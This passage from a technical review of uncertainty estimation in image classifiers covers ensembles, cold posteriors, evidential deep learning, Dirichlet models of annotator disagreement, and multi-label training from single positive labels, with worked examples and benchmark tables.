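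entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which weights are right. The table shows two pairs of networks choosing between "desk" and "monitor".

| Probabilities of "desk" | Average | Total entropy | Doubt in the data | Doubt about the model |
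|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Both pairs have the same average prediction, but only the second pair disagrees, so only there would more training data be likely to help.

Dividing the entropy this way does not distinguish co-occurring classes from ambiguous ones. Well-trained networks all reproduce the annotators' 60:40 split, both for the photograph of a desk and a monitor and for the half-hidden object. Because the networks agree, the formula attributes all the entropy in both cases to uncertainty in the data.

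### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally switch all the units back on after training. To use dropout at test time, they keep the random switching, run each example through the network perhaps 20 or 50 times, and average the softmax outputs. Each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs serves as an estimate of uncertainty about the model. This method requires training only one network, but running it many times for each example.

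An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Its prediction is the average of their softmax outputs. Ensembles use the variation that Mukhoti and colleagues saw between networks trained on the same data. Their main drawback is the computing time they need. Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single model on ImageNet and about 25 hours to train ensemble-based ones.

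The average of several networks' predictions is never more confident than the networks are on average, because its highest probability cannot exceed the mean of theirs. If the networks agree, nothing changes. If there are two labels and one network gives "desk" 0.95 while another gives it 0.05, each has a confidence of 0.95, but their average has a confidence of 0.5. Averaging lowers confidence most where the networks disagree, but it cannot help when they all make the same mistake. Hoarau discusses earlier work that makes this objection formally. The spread of the predictions measures how much they vary around their own average, but not how far that average is from the truth.

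Hoarau proposes a test of whether the reported spread can be trusted. Among examples with the same distribution of predictions, the variance should equal the average squared gap between the individual predictions and the true frequency of the label. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to a class, so the variance is 0.01. If the class is correct 70% of the time, the average squared gap is also 0.01 and the pair passes. If it is correct 90% of the time, the average squared gap is 0.05 and the pair fails. This test is stricter than ordinary calibration, which allows errors at one level of spread to cancel errors at another. But a single calibrated network with no spread would also pass, so the test can reveal a misleading average but can't show that the spread is wide enough.

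### Results on unfamiliar images

Hofman and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 23 methods on ImageNet with a 50-layer network. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar images and ranked them by each method's own measure of doubt about the model. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image ranks above a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. Among the unfamiliar images, the similar ones show classes easily confused with ImageNet's, and the distant ones show textures, plants and animals. The last column, from a separate test, is the average accuracy as the classifier rejects more and more of its least certain predictions.

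| Method | Similar unfamiliar images | Distant unfamiliar images | Accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.914 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.921 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.916 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.930 |

The ensemble and the Laplace approximation each improved on the single network by about 0.04 for distant images. Dropout did not help. The credal wrapper, which also trains several networks but represents their predictions as a set of distributions, did slightly better than the plain ensemble. Temperature scaling, which needs no additional networks, achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on distant images and did slightly better than the ensemble on similar ones.

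On CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised the score for distant images from the single network's 0.912 to 0.928, though the single network's results varied by 0.014 between runs. Dropout and the Laplace approximation scored lower than the single network, at 0.894 and 0.901. The evidence that averaging helps is therefore good for ensembles and weak for the methods that need less compute. The scores also measure how well confidence ranks images, not how far it falls on unfamiliar ones, so an ensemble could rank every unfamiliar image correctly and still give most of them a confidence of 0.9.

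The result also depends on how one measures disagreement. Hofman and colleagues tried a measure that counts disagreement only when the networks choose different top classes. It was zero for most images, both familiar and unfamiliar, because the networks usually chose the same class. Most of the useful disagreement was in the probabilities the networks assigned, so with this measure the ensemble's score for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images dropped from 0.901 to 0.799.

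In tests of choosing which examples to label next, total uncertainty mostly worked at least as well as uncertainty about the model. Model uncertainty should be a useful guide because more data can reduce it. But on one synthetic dataset, an ensemble that requested labels for the examples its members disagreed on most reached an average accuracy of only 0.783. Choosing by total uncertainty gave 0.857, and a single network with randomly chosen examples reached 0.875.

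### Cold posteriors

If the prior and the likelihood are right, Bayesian averaging should give the best predictions available from the data. But in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues sampled weights carefully from the posteriors of image and text classifiers and found that the averaged predictions were worse than those of one ordinarily trained network. The predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with T below 1. The result is called a cold posterior, and it concentrates on the MAP weights as T approaches 0.

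Sharpening the posterior reverses some of the reduction in confidence that comes from averaging. In the one-weight classifier, T = 0.25 divides the variance by four and raises the limit on confidence at distant inputs from 0.79 to 0.95. Bayes' rule does not justify sharpening, because it amounts to counting the prior and every example four times.

Laurence Aitchison offered an explanation the same year in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*. Builders of benchmark datasets often remove images on which annotators disagree. Suppose three annotators label each image independently and only images with unanimous labels are kept. If each annotator labels an image "desk" with probability p, the image is kept with that label with probability p³, so it contributes 3 log p to the log-likelihood rather than log p. The usual likelihood counts only one of the three matching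 labels, and sharpening the posterior makes up for the other two.

The same filter also removes annotator disagreement from the training data. If annotators label photographs of a desk and a monitor "desk" 60% of the time and "monitor" otherwise, three annotators will agree on "desk" for 21.6% of the photographs and on "monitor" for 6.4%. The filter discards the other 72%. Of the photographs that remain, 77% are labeled "desk", so a network trained on them would learn to give "desk" a probability of 0.77, although annotators chose it only 60% of the time. Sharper predictions can therefore score better on a curated test set without describing unfiltered photographs any better.

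Curation may not be the whole explanation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used far more computation to sample posteriors. They found little need for sharpening and traced most of the effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. Augmentation also makes it unclear how many independent examples the likelihood should count. Under both explanations, the problem lies in the likelihood rather than in averaging.

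### Dirichlet outputs

Running many networks takes a lot of computation, so some methods train one network to output a Dirichlet distribution for each example. The parameters of this Dirichlet change with the input, unlike those of the fixed Dirichlet prior used earlier on the predicted probabilities. The parameters' proportions give the average prediction, and their overall size determines how much the possible predictions vary around it.

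The table compares three Dirichlet distributions over three classes. All have the same average, 1/3 for each class, so they have the same total entropy of 1.10.

| Parameters | Typical prediction drawn from it | Doubt in the data | Doubt about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | nearly certain of one class, but which one varies | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 1, 1, 1 | anything, with all predictions equally likely | 0.83 | 0.27 |
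| 8, 8, 8 | close to 1/3 for every class | 1.06 | 0.04 |

The possible predictions form a triangle whose corners represent certainty about a class. The first distribution concentrates at the corners and the last at the centre, but a softmax would give the same output for all three.

Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the best-known way to train such a network. As Sensoy and colleagues describe it, the method makes two changes to an ordinary classifier:

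1. Replace the softmax with a function that turns each logit into a non-negative number, the evidence for that class. Adding 1 to each gives the Dirichlet parameters.
2. Replace the cross-entropy with the expected squared error under this Dirichlet, plus a penalty that pulls it towards the flat distribution.

The evidence acts like a count of similar past examples. With no evidence, the parameters are 1, 1 and 1, which amounts to "I do not know". Evidence of 7 for each class gives 8, 8 and 8, which indicates strong evidence that the classes are equally probable. Because the parameters never fall below 1, this version cannot produce a distribution concentrated at the corners.

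### Does evidential training measure doubt about the model?

Training labels show which classes annotators chose, but not how uncertain a network should be about the class probabilities. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, show how training fails without the penalty. If the loss depends only on the average prediction, Dirichlet parameters of 7, 5 and 1 give the same loss as 70, 50 and 10, so the data do not determine the spread. If training instead averages the loss over predictions drawn from the Dirichlet, any spread raises the expected loss, because the usual losses are convex. The best solution then puts all its probability on a single prediction, however few examples there are.

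The penalty prevents this collapse, but it then determines the answer. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive what a flexible network learns with unlimited data. For the common version that uses cross-entropy, with a penalty of strength λ, the parameter for each class is

1 + (share of labels for the class) / λ

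For a photograph that annotators label "desk" 60% of the time, "monitor" 40% and "zebra" never, the Dirichlet parameters are 7, 5 and 1 with λ = 0.1, and 61, 41 and 1 with λ = 0.01. The usual measure of uncertainty, the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters, is 0.23 with λ = 0.1 and 0.03 with λ = 0.01. The formula does not include the number of training photographs, although uncertainty about the model should shrink as data accumulate.

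Shen and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. As they enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose, but the measured uncertainty about the model stayed almost constant. The measured uncertainty in the data changed with λ, although λ is unrelated to the images.

To test the spread, Jürgens and colleagues generated data with known probabilities, trained an ordinary network on each of 100 resampled datasets, and measured how much the predictions varied. An evidential network's spread should be about the same as this variation. Without the penalty, the spread was far too narrow in one version and changed from run to run in the other. With the penalty, it was wider but still differed substantially from the variation among the ordinary networks, especially where there were no training data. Changing λ from 0.001 to 0.5 did not fix the mismatch.

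Neither group concludes that the outputs are useless. To detect unfamiliar examples, a method only has to rank them as more uncertain than familiar ones, and Jürgens and colleagues think this explains the good results in earlier studies. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks are really detectors of unfamiliar inputs, trained to give large parameters to familiar examples. In their tests, reducing λ always improved detection, even though smaller values make the reported uncertainty on familiar examples arbitrarily small.

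Defenders have mostly replied by redefining what the uncertainty means. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training loss follows from a generalised form of Bayes' rule, in which a temperature sets how many counts each label adds. The evidence is then a valid set of counts, and the spread describes uncertainty about the class probabilities for fixed network weights. But Liu and colleagues accept that this uncertainty does not reach zero with unlimited data. Their argument makes the method coherent without restoring the claim that the spread measures how much the network has yet to learn.

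*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential training to clicks on ranked results, accepts the theoretical objection but keeps the method as a useful heuristic. It relies on a reward for spread-out distributions and on stopping training early. That is reasonable if the method ranks inputs well by uncertainty, but the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues casts doubt on that too. Their evidential network scored 0.743 on distant unfamiliar images, below the single ordinary network's 0.779. PostNet, a related method, scored 0.564, not far above guessing.

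Shen and colleagues propose restoring the missing uncertainty about the weights by training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and mistakes, and its estimate of model uncertainty did shrink with more data. It needs only one pass per example, but the developer still has to train the whole group first.

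### When annotators disagree about emotions

A Dirichlet can also describe the labels that different people give to the same example. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses one for emotions in speech, which people often label differently. Its main dataset, IEMOCAP, has 10,039 utterances by ten actors, each labelled by three annotators. All three agreed on only 24% of the utterances. Another 25% had no single most common label, and developers usually discard these. Annotators could choose several emotions at once and did so in 1,272 of 30,117 evaluations.

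Suppose three annotators label an utterance, and one chooses emotion A, another B and the third C. For a second utterance, each annotator chooses all three emotions. The average label is 1/3 for each emotion in both cases, so a network trained on averages cannot distinguish them. Wu and colleagues instead choose the Dirichlet parameters that make the individual answers most probable.

For the first utterance, each answer lies at a corner of the triangle. Wu and colleagues smooth the answers slightly because a zero probability makes training unstable. With smoothed answers such as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the best parameters are about 0.26 for every class. These values concentrate the Dirichlet at the corners, which indicates that the annotators gave definite but conflicting answers. For the second utterance, all three answers lie exactly at the centre if each is entered as a single mixed label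 of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The likelihood then keeps rising as the parameters grow, so the distribution narrows around the centre, which indicates that the annotators all gave the same mixed answer.

The distinction depends on how the answers enter the loss. Wu and colleagues' published formula uses labels with exactly one emotion each. If an answer of "A, B and C" enters as three separate labels, the second utterance has nine labels, three for each emotion. Because the loss averages over labels, it is then the same for both utterances, and the advantage disappears.

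A concentrated Dirichlet also doesn't always mean the same thing. In *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict a Dirichlet built by adding each class's votes to a flat prior. Ignoring their extra "can't solve" option, one vote each for A, B and C gives parameters of 2, 2 and 2, and ten votes each gives 11, 11 and 11. Here a Dirichlet concentrated at the centre means that many people voted and their votes split evenly, whereas in the emotion example it represents agreement.

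Wu and colleagues compared four ways to train the same network: majority labels, average labels, the Dirichlet loss, and the Dirichlet loss combined with the loss for average labels. They measured how well the network's entropy separated utterances with a majority label from those without one, on IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast, a larger collection of natural speech.

| Training | Accuracy where a majority exists, IEMOCAP | Detection score, IEMOCAP | Detection score, MSP-Podcast |
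|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 77.7% | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Average labels | 72.3% | 0.834 | 0.820 |
| Dirichlet | 72.2% | 0.832 | 0.828 |
| Combination | 75.8% | 0.856 | 0.843 |

The detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve, with majority-label utterances as the positive class. Random guessing would therefore score about 0.75 on IEMOCAP and 0.80 on MSP-Podcast, so the gains are smaller than they look. On MSP-Podcast, the best network scores only about 0.04 above guessing. The combination did best in all five IEMOCAP splits, while the Dirichlet loss alone did no better there than training on average labels.

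The study also did not test whether the network could tell an utterance that different annotators labelled A, B and C from one where every annotator heard all three emotions, which is the distinction that sets the Dirichlet apart. Wu and colleagues computed the entropy from the average prediction, which is the same for a distribution concentrated at the corners and one concentrated at the centre.

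Even a network that could do so would not establish which emotions were present. Annotators may choose several labels because they hear a mixture or because they cannot decide, and Wu and colleagues interpret three identical mixed answers as shared uncertainty. The dataset does not separately record what each speaker felt. The same problem would arise with photographs if annotators could give only one label, because a desk with a monitor would produce conflicting one-hot labels, just as a half-hidden object would. The predicted probabilities also still sum to one.

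Another experiment suggests that the labels matter more than the loss. Wu and colleagues retrained the combined network with the same Dirichlet loss, but whenever an utterance had a majority label, they replaced all its labels with that one. This removed most of the disagreement the network was meant to learn from. On one test split, the network's detection score fell from 0.880 to 0.739, slightly below the 0.76 expected from guessing.

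## The case for changing the labels and the outputs

With all the remedies so far, the network still has to choose one class, and the aim is to make it less confident in that choice. Another view is that the network shouldn't have to choose, because a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it has two right answers. A developer who wants to know what is in the picture should have the network predict separately whether each class is present, and should train it on labels that mark each class as present or absent.

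### Sigmoid outputs and binary cross-entropy

A sigmoid output turns each logit into a probability without reference to the other classes:

probability that class k is present = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit of k))

Applying a sigmoid to logits of 2, 1 and 0 for desk, monitor and lamp gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which sum to 2.11. Adding 10 to all three logits raises every probability above 0.9999, but would leave softmax probabilities unchanged. Strong evidence for both a desk and a monitor therefore no longer produces the same output as weak evidence for both.

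The usual loss for these outputs is binary cross-entropy. The label y for each class is 1 if the class is present and 0 if it is absent, and the loss for an output q is

−y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

summed over the classes. If the labels record a desk, a monitor and no zebra, the best outputs are 1, 1 and 0, which a softmax cannot produce. For the half-hidden object, complete labels would record only a desk 60% of the time and only a monitor 40% of the time, so the best outputs are 0.6 and 0.4. Sigmoids trained on complete labels can therefore distinguish the two photographs.

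Sigmoid outputs do not prevent overconfidence on finite data, because a flexible network can still lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

### Why new outputs need new labels

Suppose a developer replaces the softmax with sigmoids but keeps one label per photograph and marks every other class absent. When 60% of annotators write "desk" and 40% write "monitor", the average loss for the desk output has the same formula as the softmax loss, so the best desk output is again 0.6 and the best monitor output is again 0.4.

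| Labels for the photograph | Best softmax output | Best sigmoid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One label, other classes marked absent | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Both objects labelled | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The softmax values in the second row assume that the two labels share the target equally. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) derives the same result for a softmax trained on each of two correct labels equally often. Only complete labels combined with sigmoids give the right answer. When each photograph has exactly one label, the shares of the labels sum to one, and so do the ideal sigmoid outputs, although sigmoids don't have to sum to one.

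### Separate probabilities and the joint distribution

Even correct probabilities for each class leave something open, namely which combinations of classes are likely. If a desk has probability 0.6 and a monitor has probability 0.4, several joint distributions are possible:

| Combination | Exactly one is present | Presence is independent | Monitors appear only with desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
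| Desk only | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Monitor only | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The probability that the photograph shows at least one of them is 1, 0.76 or 0.60, depending on the column. Binary cross-entropy is the same in all three cases because each of its terms involves only one class. The network outputs K numbers for K classes, while a full joint distribution needs 2^K − 1.

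The gap matters only when the network is uncertain. If both probabilities are 1, both objects are certainly present, so the probability of every combination is already determined. When the network is uncertain, a developer can model the combinations directly. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Liu, Perantoni and colleagues, 2025) reviews satellite-image classifiers, including networks that predict the classes one after another, so that an earlier prediction can influence a later one.

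### One-versus-all training for single-label tasks

Some developers use sigmoids even when each example has only one correct class, because all the outputs can then be low for an unfamiliar example. This is one-versus-all training. The simplest measure of its confidence is the largest sigmoid output, but that is high even when two classes both score highly. Wójcik, Grela and colleagues (2022), in *SLOVA*, instead multiply each class's probability by the probability that every other class is absent:

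confidence in class k = p(k) × product of (1 − p(j)) over all other classes j

With outputs of 0.95 for "desk", 0.90 for "monitor" and 0.01 for "zebra", the formula lowers the confidence in "desk" from 0.95 to 0.09. That is sensible if the task allows only one answer, since two classes have high outputs. But if the photograph shows both objects, the high outputs were correct and the formula makes them look doubtful. With outputs of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the corresponding probability that none of the classes is correct is 0.94.

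Wójcik and colleagues also analyse inputs very far from the training data, where each sigmoid tends towards 0 or 1. If the two are equally likely and independent across ten classes, the largest output approaches 1 with probability 99.9%. The new confidence approaches 1 only if exactly one sigmoid does, which has a probability of about 1%. (Their theorem gives 1/2^K, or 0.1%, but that is the probability for one particular class.)

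### Learning from a single positive label

Labelling images completely takes a lot of work, because someone has to check every class in every image. In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) study how well a network can learn to identify every class in an image when each training image has one confirmed label and the other classes are unknown. Many existing datasets are labelled this way. For example, iNaturalist has many photographs of insects on plants where only the insect or the plant is labelled.

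If the loss ignored the unknown classes, it would reward high probabilities for the labelled classes and never penalise any output, so the network could minimise it by predicting that every class is present in every image. The usual alternative is to assume that all unlabelled classes are absent, which Cole and colleagues call "assume negative". On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 classes and an average of 2.9 per image, this assumption is correct for about 98% of the unlabelled classes. The rest are classes that appear in the image alongside the labelled one.

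Giving each assumed negative less weight can reduce these errors. With 80 classes, Cole and colleagues use a weight of 1/79. If annotators choose a class with probability p, its best output becomes p / (p + (1 − p)/79). The desk and monitor photograph then gets 0.99 and 0.98, which is nearly right. But the half-hidden object gets the same outputs, because reweighting treats the classes annotators choose as all present in every photograph instead of as alternatives. Even a class that only 1% of annotators choose gets 0.44.

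### The expected number of labels as a prior

Cole and colleagues also propose using the average number of classes per image, k, as extra information. Their loss rewards high probabilities for the observed labels and adds

λ × ((average total of the predicted probabilities − k) / number of classes)²

where the average runs over a batch of training images. Like weight decay, this squared penalty corresponds to a normal prior, but the prior is on label sets and is centred on k. Unlike the priors on weights and softmax probabilities, it can favour answers that contain several classes.

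To see its effect, we can treat the penalty as an exact requirement on the photograph that 60% of annotators label "desk" and 40% label "monitor":

| Required total | Desk | Monitor | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A total of 1 reproduces the softmax answer and a total of 2 gives the right one, so k supplies all the missing information. An average over several photographs is less informative. For example, if a batch has one photograph of a desk and monitor and one of the half-hidden object, the true average is 1.5 classes, but the best solution gives each photograph outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 because their labels have the same distribution.

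Cole and colleagues found that this penalty did not work well alone, so they combined it with a running estimate of the missing labels. Their method, ROLE, trains the classifier and a table of estimated labels together, encouraging them to agree while keeping both close to the expected number of positive labels. They reason that networks fit informative labels faster than arbitrary ones, so correct estimates should be the easiest to learn.

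The table gives their results as mean average precision. For each class, this measure ranks all test images by their score for that class, and it is higher when the images containing the class are nearer the top. The results are then averaged over the classes, and a perfect score is 100. VOC and NUS-WIDE are photograph collections with an average of 1.5 and 1.9 classes per image. CUB has 312 attributes of birds, about 31 of them per image.

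| Training | VOC | COCO | NUS-WIDE | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete labels | 89.1 | 75.8 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| One label, assume negative | 85.1 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| One label, expected-number penalty | 85.5 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 20.0 |
| One label, assume negative with label smoothing | 86.5 | 69.2 | 50.5 | 16.6 |
| One label, ROLE | 88.2 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 16.8 |

The last two rows also use a better training schedule, which at first trains only the final layer. Cole and colleagues write that the penalty alone typically does worse than assuming negatives, but it did slightly better in six of their eight comparisons. Label smoothing, which here raises the target for an unlabelled class from 0 to 0.05, came close to the more elaborate ROLE on COCO and NUS-WIDE.

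A classifier can have high average precision and still give the wrong probabilities. Cole and colleagues picked each image's one label at random from the classes present. With unlimited data, training that treats every unlabeled class as absent would then give each class in a four-class image a probability of 0.25 and every absent class 0. The ranking would be perfect, but all four probabilities would be far too low.

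### How much the number of labels helps

Xie, Xiao and Huang, in *Label-Aware Global Consistency for Multi-Label Learning with Single Positive Labels*, object that developers often do not know the true number of labels, k. But Cole and colleagues found in their experiments that ROLE performed about as well with k estimated from only five fully labelled images as with the true value.

Gharib, Murena and Klami (2025), in *Single-positive Multi-label Learning with Label Cardinality*, measured how much it helps to know the number of classes per image more precisely. Their simplest method uses only the average and maximum number of classes, and penalises outputs for unlabelled classes that fall outside a range derived from these two numbers. On COCO, mean average precision was 64.3 when unlabelled classes were assumed negative, 71.4 with the simplest method, 73.5 with the exact count for every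 image, and 76.4 with complete labels. On CUB, exact counts, which don't show which classes are present, raised it only from the simplest method's 21.6 to 21.7, compared with 32.7 for complete labels.

Most studies in this field tune their methods on fully labelled validation images, which a developer with only single labels would not have. When Gharib and colleagues tuned on single labels instead, the strongest competing method's score on COCO fell from 73.1 to 70.7, while their simple method's score barely changed.

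Some theoretical results seem more optimistic. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) derives an estimate of the full multi-label loss from single labels, and Liu et al. (2025), in *Can Class-Priors Help Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning?*, do the same using estimated class frequencies, which they prove converge to the true ones. But the photograph of the desk and monitor and the one of the half-hidden object have the same distribution of single labels, so these methods, like any other, can tell them apart only with further assumptions, such as how annotators choose a label or what a monitor looks like in other photographs.

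### When annotators name the most obvious object

*Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2023) points out that assuming annotators choose at random is convenient but unrealistic. People tend to name the object that stands out. If they always write "desk" and never "coffee mug", the ideal output for the mug is 0, the same as for a zebra, so even the ranking of present objects above absent ones is lost.

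Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, measured the damage on COCO by keeping one label per image, either the class that covered the largest area or the one that a classifier recognised most confidently.

| Training | Most confident class kept | Largest class kept |
|---|---|---|
| Complete labels | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Plain binary cross-entropy | 56.3 | 46.1 |
| ROLE | 57.8 | 47.4 |
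| Best method | 69.8 | 58.4 |

ROLE lost nearly all its advantage. Part of the difficulty is that overlooked objects look different from prominent ones. Jin and colleagues show that handbags photographed as the main object do not resemble handbags in the background of other scenes.

Their own method, the best in the table, therefore builds two average representations of each class, one from images labelled with the class and one from images without that label in which both the network and CLIP predict the class. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a handbag". When a class ranks among the top three for an image under the second representation but not the first, the method may raise its training target. Only 17% of the classes selected this way were really present, compared with 1.5% for a random choice, so the method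 uses soft targets instead of marking these classes present. *More Reliable Pseudo-Labels, Better Performance* (Tran et al., 2025) also uses predictions from a vision-language model, with a loss designed to limit the harm from wrong ones. Both methods get much of the missing information from outside the single labels.

### Multi-label training on ImageNet

In *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations*, Verelst, Rubenstein and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to ImageNet. Standard training uses random crops of each image, and the image's single label can be wrong for a crop. For example, a crop from a photograph labelled "zebra" may contain only a giraffe that stood beside the zebra.

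Their method has three parts:

1. During training, keep a running average of the network's scores for each region of each image.
2. Penalise the network when its scores for a new crop differ from the stored scores for that region.
3. For each class, find the images with the highest running scores and stop treating the class as absent there. The number of such images is the number labelled with the class multiplied by the expected number of classes per image, about 1.2 for ImageNet.

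The third step excludes likely objects from the loss for absent classes but does not mark them as present. On COCO, marking them as present lowered mean average precision from 72.0 to 64.1, probably because the network then trained on its own mistakes.

Verelst and colleagues fine-tuned a 50-layer network and tested it on ImageNet's validation images, using more complete human labels. The table groups the results by the number of correct labels per image.

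| Training | All images | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 66.3 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 22.5 |
| Assume negative | 81.4 | 88.0 | 60.0 | 36.8 | 21.8 |
| Full method | 82.2 | 88.8 | 61.4 | 36.8 | 21.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning with binary cross-entropy on the original single labels. The improvement was largest for images with one label, so better recognition of co-occurring classes can't be the main cause. It probably arose because average precision compares a class's scores across images, while softmax training only compares classes within an image. The full method added 0.8 points overall and 1.4 for images with two labels, but it scored below the original network for images with four or more. Verelst and colleagues attribute this pattern to the expected number of labels, 1.2, which favours images with one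 or two labels.

### ReLabel: machine-made labels for each region

Yun and colleagues changed ImageNet's training labels instead. Doing this by hand would have taken too long, since five experts had needed more than three months to label 2,000 images and the training set has 1.28 million. They relabeled the images with a stronger classifier that had first been trained on a much larger collection.

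Their method, ReLabel, removes this classifier's averaging over the whole image, leaving a 15-by-15 grid of class scores. It stores the five highest-scoring classes for each image. During training, it averages the stored scores over the part of the grid that matches each random crop, applies a softmax, and uses the result as the target. A crop of a field might be labelled mostly "ox", and a crop of the building behind it mostly "barn". Labelling the training set took about 10 hours of GPU time.

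A 50-layer network trained on these labels reached an accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.5% for the original labels. To find the cause, Yun and colleagues removed each feature in turn:

| Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Several classes, matched to the crop | 78.9% |
| Several classes, same for the whole image | 78.5% |
| One class, matched to the crop | 78.4% |
| One class, same for the whole image | 77.5% |

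Allowing several classes and matching them to the crop both helped, but a single machine-made label per image was no better than the original label. Accuracy also depended on the classifier that made the labels, falling to 76.1% with a weaker one.

Unlike uniform label smoothing, ReLabel can move probability from "desk" to "monitor" without also giving some to "zebra". But its targets still sum to one, so a crop that clearly shows both an ox and a barn might get 0.5 for each, just like a crop in which the annotator could not decide between them.

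### A prior that carries information about co-occurrence

A prior can also record which classes tend to appear together. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors*, add such a prior to CLIP without retraining it. CLIP's scores normally pass through a softmax, so an obvious object suppresses the others. For each new image, the method works as follows:

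1. Compute the softmax probabilities and take the most probable class as the anchor.
2. If the anchor's probability is above 0.5, add a correction to the logit of every other class.
3. Update the running estimates of how common each class is and how often each pair occurs together, using the uncorrected probabilities.

The correction for class k is

log(probability of k given the anchor / probability of k overall)

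If a monitor's appearance does not depend on whether there is a desk, then learning that there is a desk does not change the image evidence for the monitor. Under Bayes' rule, only the prior changes, from how common monitors are in general to how common they are beside desks.

Suppose the logits are again 8 for "desk", 6 for "monitor" and 0 for "zebra", with probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003. If monitors appear in 10% of all photographs and 50% of those with desks, the correction adds log 5, or 1.6, to the monitor's logit. If zebras are a hundred times rarer beside desks than elsewhere, it subtracts 4.6 from the zebra's logit. The probabilities become 0.60, 0.40 and 0.000002, which no single temperature could produce.

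Averaged over five test sets, the correction raised mean average precision from 57.3 to 69.2 for one version of CLIP and from 62.6 to 71.8 for another. On COCO, it helped images with eight or more classes (41.1 to 51.6) about as much as those with one or two (62.8 to 73.9). These gains are the best evidence in favour of a prior for co-occurring classes, but they concern only ranking. The corrected probabilities still sum to one, and Li and colleagues did not test the calibration of these probabilities.

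### Where co-occurrence priors mislead

The correction depends on the anchor being right. Li and colleagues split the images with confident anchors according to whether the anchor was really present:

| Test set | Share with wrong anchor | Anchor right | Anchor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO 2014 | 6% | 61.6 → 69.1 | 22.4 → 23.8 |
| VOC 2007 | 11% | 85.1 → 92.2 | 24.9 → 21.2 |
| NUS-WIDE | 41% | 70.4 → 81.0 | 12.7 → 13.2 |

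On COCO, wrong anchors often belonged to the right kind of scene. If CLIP mistakes an oven for a refrigerator, the prior still favours things found in kitchens. VOC has only 20 classes, which are less alike, and CLIP sometimes mistook a table for an aeroplane. The prior then favoured classes that tend to appear with aeroplanes.

Even a correct anchor can mislead when a class appears without its usual companion. For a desk with no monitor, and logits of 8 for "desk", 4 for "monitor" and 0 for "zebra", the same correction raises the probability of "monitor" from 0.02 to 0.08. The error is larger when the correction lowers the probability of an object that is present. If a zebra stands beside the desk, and the logits are 8 for "desk", 0 for "monitor" and 6 for "zebra", the probability of "zebra" falls from 0.12 to 0.001. Li and colleagues show that rare classes benefit on average, but a rare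 class can appear in its usual surroundings, and they report no separate results for unusual combinations.

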